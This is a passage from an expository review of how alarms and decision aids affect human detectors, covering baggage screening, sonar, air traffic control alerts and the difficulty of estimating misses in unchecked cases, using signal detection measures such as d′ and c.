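Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, found that a detector's false alarms can also cause misses. They analysed data from 99 professional screeners who each judged 534 images. Bombs appeared in 12% of the images, and guns and knives in 6% each. The detector was designed to detect only explosives. It detected 75% of the bombs and raised false alarms on 7% of the other bags, which gives a conservative criterion (c of about +0.40). The screeners knew its hit and false-alarm rates.

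The three groups of screeners received the same number of false alarms, but on different bags. One group's false alarms were all on harmless bags, another's were all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and the third group's were split evenly between the two. The screeners' final false-alarm rates did not differ significantly between groups, and every group detected between 90% and 93% of the bombs. But the screeners who had misplaced alarms on bags with weapons missed about eight percentage points more of the knives.

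The extra alarms lowered the hit rate for knives without a matching fall in false alarms, which is a loss of sensitivity and not a liberal shift. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners may stop searching once they have dealt with the alarm. This may not fully explain the loss. In the group with half of each kind, only a quarter of the knife images had a misplaced alarm, yet screeners missed about as many knives as in the group where half did. Counting only the targets that an aid looks for would leave out this loss. Huegli and colleagues also cite Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022) on baggage screening as evidence that people often fail to make the best use of an aid.

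The newest baggage study provides less evidence about thresholds. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had graduate students search simulated metro baggage images, 30% of which contained forbidden items. The analysis covers 18 people, six for each level of the aid's reliability (70%, 80% or 90% of images judged correctly). The aid always had a neutral c, although targets this rare would call for a more conservative threshold if misses and false alarms were equally bad.

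With a plain yes/no alarm, the students' d′ was higher than the aid's by about 70% for the least reliable aid, 41% for the middle one and 11% for the most reliable. With a graded alarm at 90% reliability, their d′ was 1.87, well below the aid's 2.56. Zhou does not report c. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, reasoning that this person had not understood or followed the instructions. But many participants in other experiments did worse than their aid, so the exclusion may make the combination of human and aid look better than it was. The results are also weak evidence because each group had only six people.

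Trained operators' trust in an aid may also be a poor guide to how well they perform with it. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 active-duty military personnel formally trained to search sonar images for seabed threats. Over more than 24 hours without sleep, they used an aid that missed some targets and raised some false alarms. Their accuracy with the aid held steady, but their trust in it fell, and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right.

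### Safety alerts in air traffic control

Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, studied alarms in live use by comparing computer records from US air traffic facilities with recordings of what controllers said around the time of each alert. Conflict alerts warn that two aircraft may come too close, and low-altitude warnings indicate that an aircraft may be too near the ground or an obstacle.

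Conflict-alert software projects each aircraft's path a set time ahead and sounds an alarm if the predicted distance between two aircraft is below the safe minimum. Designers deliberately make it liberal. Projecting further ahead has much the same effect as lowering the alarm threshold: fewer alerts come too late to be useful, but more alerts concern conflicts that a planned turn would have prevented anyway.

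| Alert | Number of alerts | Alerts with a response |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict, cruising aircraft | 231 | 38% |
| Conflict, near airports | 376 | 56% |
| Low altitude, cruising aircraft | 46 | 9% |
| Low altitude, near airports | 132 | 39% |

A response here means a spoken message to a pilot or another controller that dealt with the situation. Unanswered alerts were not necessarily rejected, so they do not show that controllers had a very conservative criterion after an alarm. A controller who looked at the screen and correctly saw no danger would leave the same record as one who never noticed the alert. In other cases, the pilot was still talking to the previous controller or had already moved on to the next.

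Many of the aircraft were also on military, training or helicopter flights whose movements the controllers had agreed in advance. These flights made up 52% of the cruising aircraft in conflict alerts and 85% of those in low-altitude warnings. And 31% of the conflict alerts for cruising aircraft ended within about 12 seconds, before a controller could have recognised the problem, spoken to the pilot and had the aircraft respond.

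Among aircraft that received a response to a conflict, 67% received it before the alert sounded. If that share applies to cruising aircraft, of every 100 conflict alerts, 62 had no response, about 25 had one beforehand and about 13 had a first response afterwards. In the 25 cases, the controller had already decided "signal" without the aid. When controllers first responded after an alert, they typically took more than a minute to issue a traffic advisory, so a study with a short time limit would count many of these responses as refusals.

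Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts and 87% to 97% of low-altitude warnings gave controllers no useful information. These figures appear to combine alerts that controllers did not respond to with alerts that came after controllers had already acted. They are therefore estimates of how often alerts were redundant, not how often they were false.

They also cite research suggesting that people do better without an alert if its reliability is below 70%, and they argue that these alerts fall far short of that. But reliability there usually means the share of all cases that an aid gets right, including those where it correctly gives no alert. The hypothetical cargo screener described earlier was right about 95% of items, even though only 15% of its alarms were true. We therefore cannot tell from the share of useful alerts whether controllers would do better without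 the system.

None of the 1,573 conflict alerts and 480 low-altitude warnings in the wider sample led to an official error, such as a loss of the required distance between aircraft. This is reassuring about the unanswered alerts but does not show that every alert was false, because once a controller has turned an aircraft, nobody can observe whether it would have come too close to another. In *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (2008), the same researchers conclude that standard signal detection theory does not fully explain these decisions, because controllers often act independently of an alert or wait for more information after it.

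*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, by Wickens, Rice and colleagues, examined 497 conflict alerts using radar tracks, which can reveal actions that voice recordings miss. The researchers classified each alert as true or false and checked whether an aircraft had changed course. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, by Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), experts classified 313 conflict alerts as false, nearly all of those they reviewed, partly because position sensors were misaligned. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 73% said that false alerts increased their workload and 38% said that they reduced their awareness of the situation. Because there were almost no true alerts, researchers could not calculate a hit rate after an alarm, and so could not calculate c.

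### Cases that nobody checks

Outside the laboratory, people usually check only the cases that someone has flagged. A clinic does further tests on the women it recalls, and an airport opens the bags its screeners reject. The other women go home and the other bags go onto the aircraft, so nobody knows how many of them were misses.

Suppose a clinic examines 10,000 people, recalls 700 and confirms cancer in 70. We can estimate the false-alarm rate at about 6% without following up the 9,300 people who weren't recalled, because nearly all of them are healthy. But we can't calculate the hit rate without knowing how many of them had cancer.

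| Undetected cancers | Hit rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 2.68 | +0.19 |
| 70 | 0.50 | 1.52 | +0.76 |

The records show that 10% of recalls were correct, but they are not enough to separate bias from sensitivity. They could have come from either a skilled reader with a nearly neutral criterion or a much weaker reader with a strongly conservative one.

The aid can make this problem worse. If people are more likely to check a case after an alarm, they will find a larger share of the signals the aid marked than of those it missed, and its silence will look more reliable than it is. The operator's criterion when the aid is silent is the hardest to estimate from such records, because a signal that both the aid and the operator miss usually leaves no trace.

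In a trial that randomly assigns cases to be viewed with or without an aid, the two groups should contain about the same share of signals. The ratio of confirmed detections then estimates the ratio of the two hit rates, even though neither rate is known. If the aided group has more detections and no more false alarms, sensitivity has improved. If it has more of both, the operators may only have become more liberal, and the trial cannot show whether sensitivity also improved without an estimate of the misses.

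Later events reveal some misses. Kunar notes that a missed cancer may appear on a later scan or cause symptoms. Researchers can also find misses by inserting cases with a known answer, as Evans and colleagues did with a mammogram. Airports do this routinely by projecting images of weapons and bombs into x-rays of real bags and recording whether screeners report them. But the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* warns that researchers have not confirmed that the resulting detection rates are reliable or valid. The projected images also raise the share of bags that seem to contain a prohibited item to about 2% to 4%, which may make screeners more liberal than they would be with only real threats.
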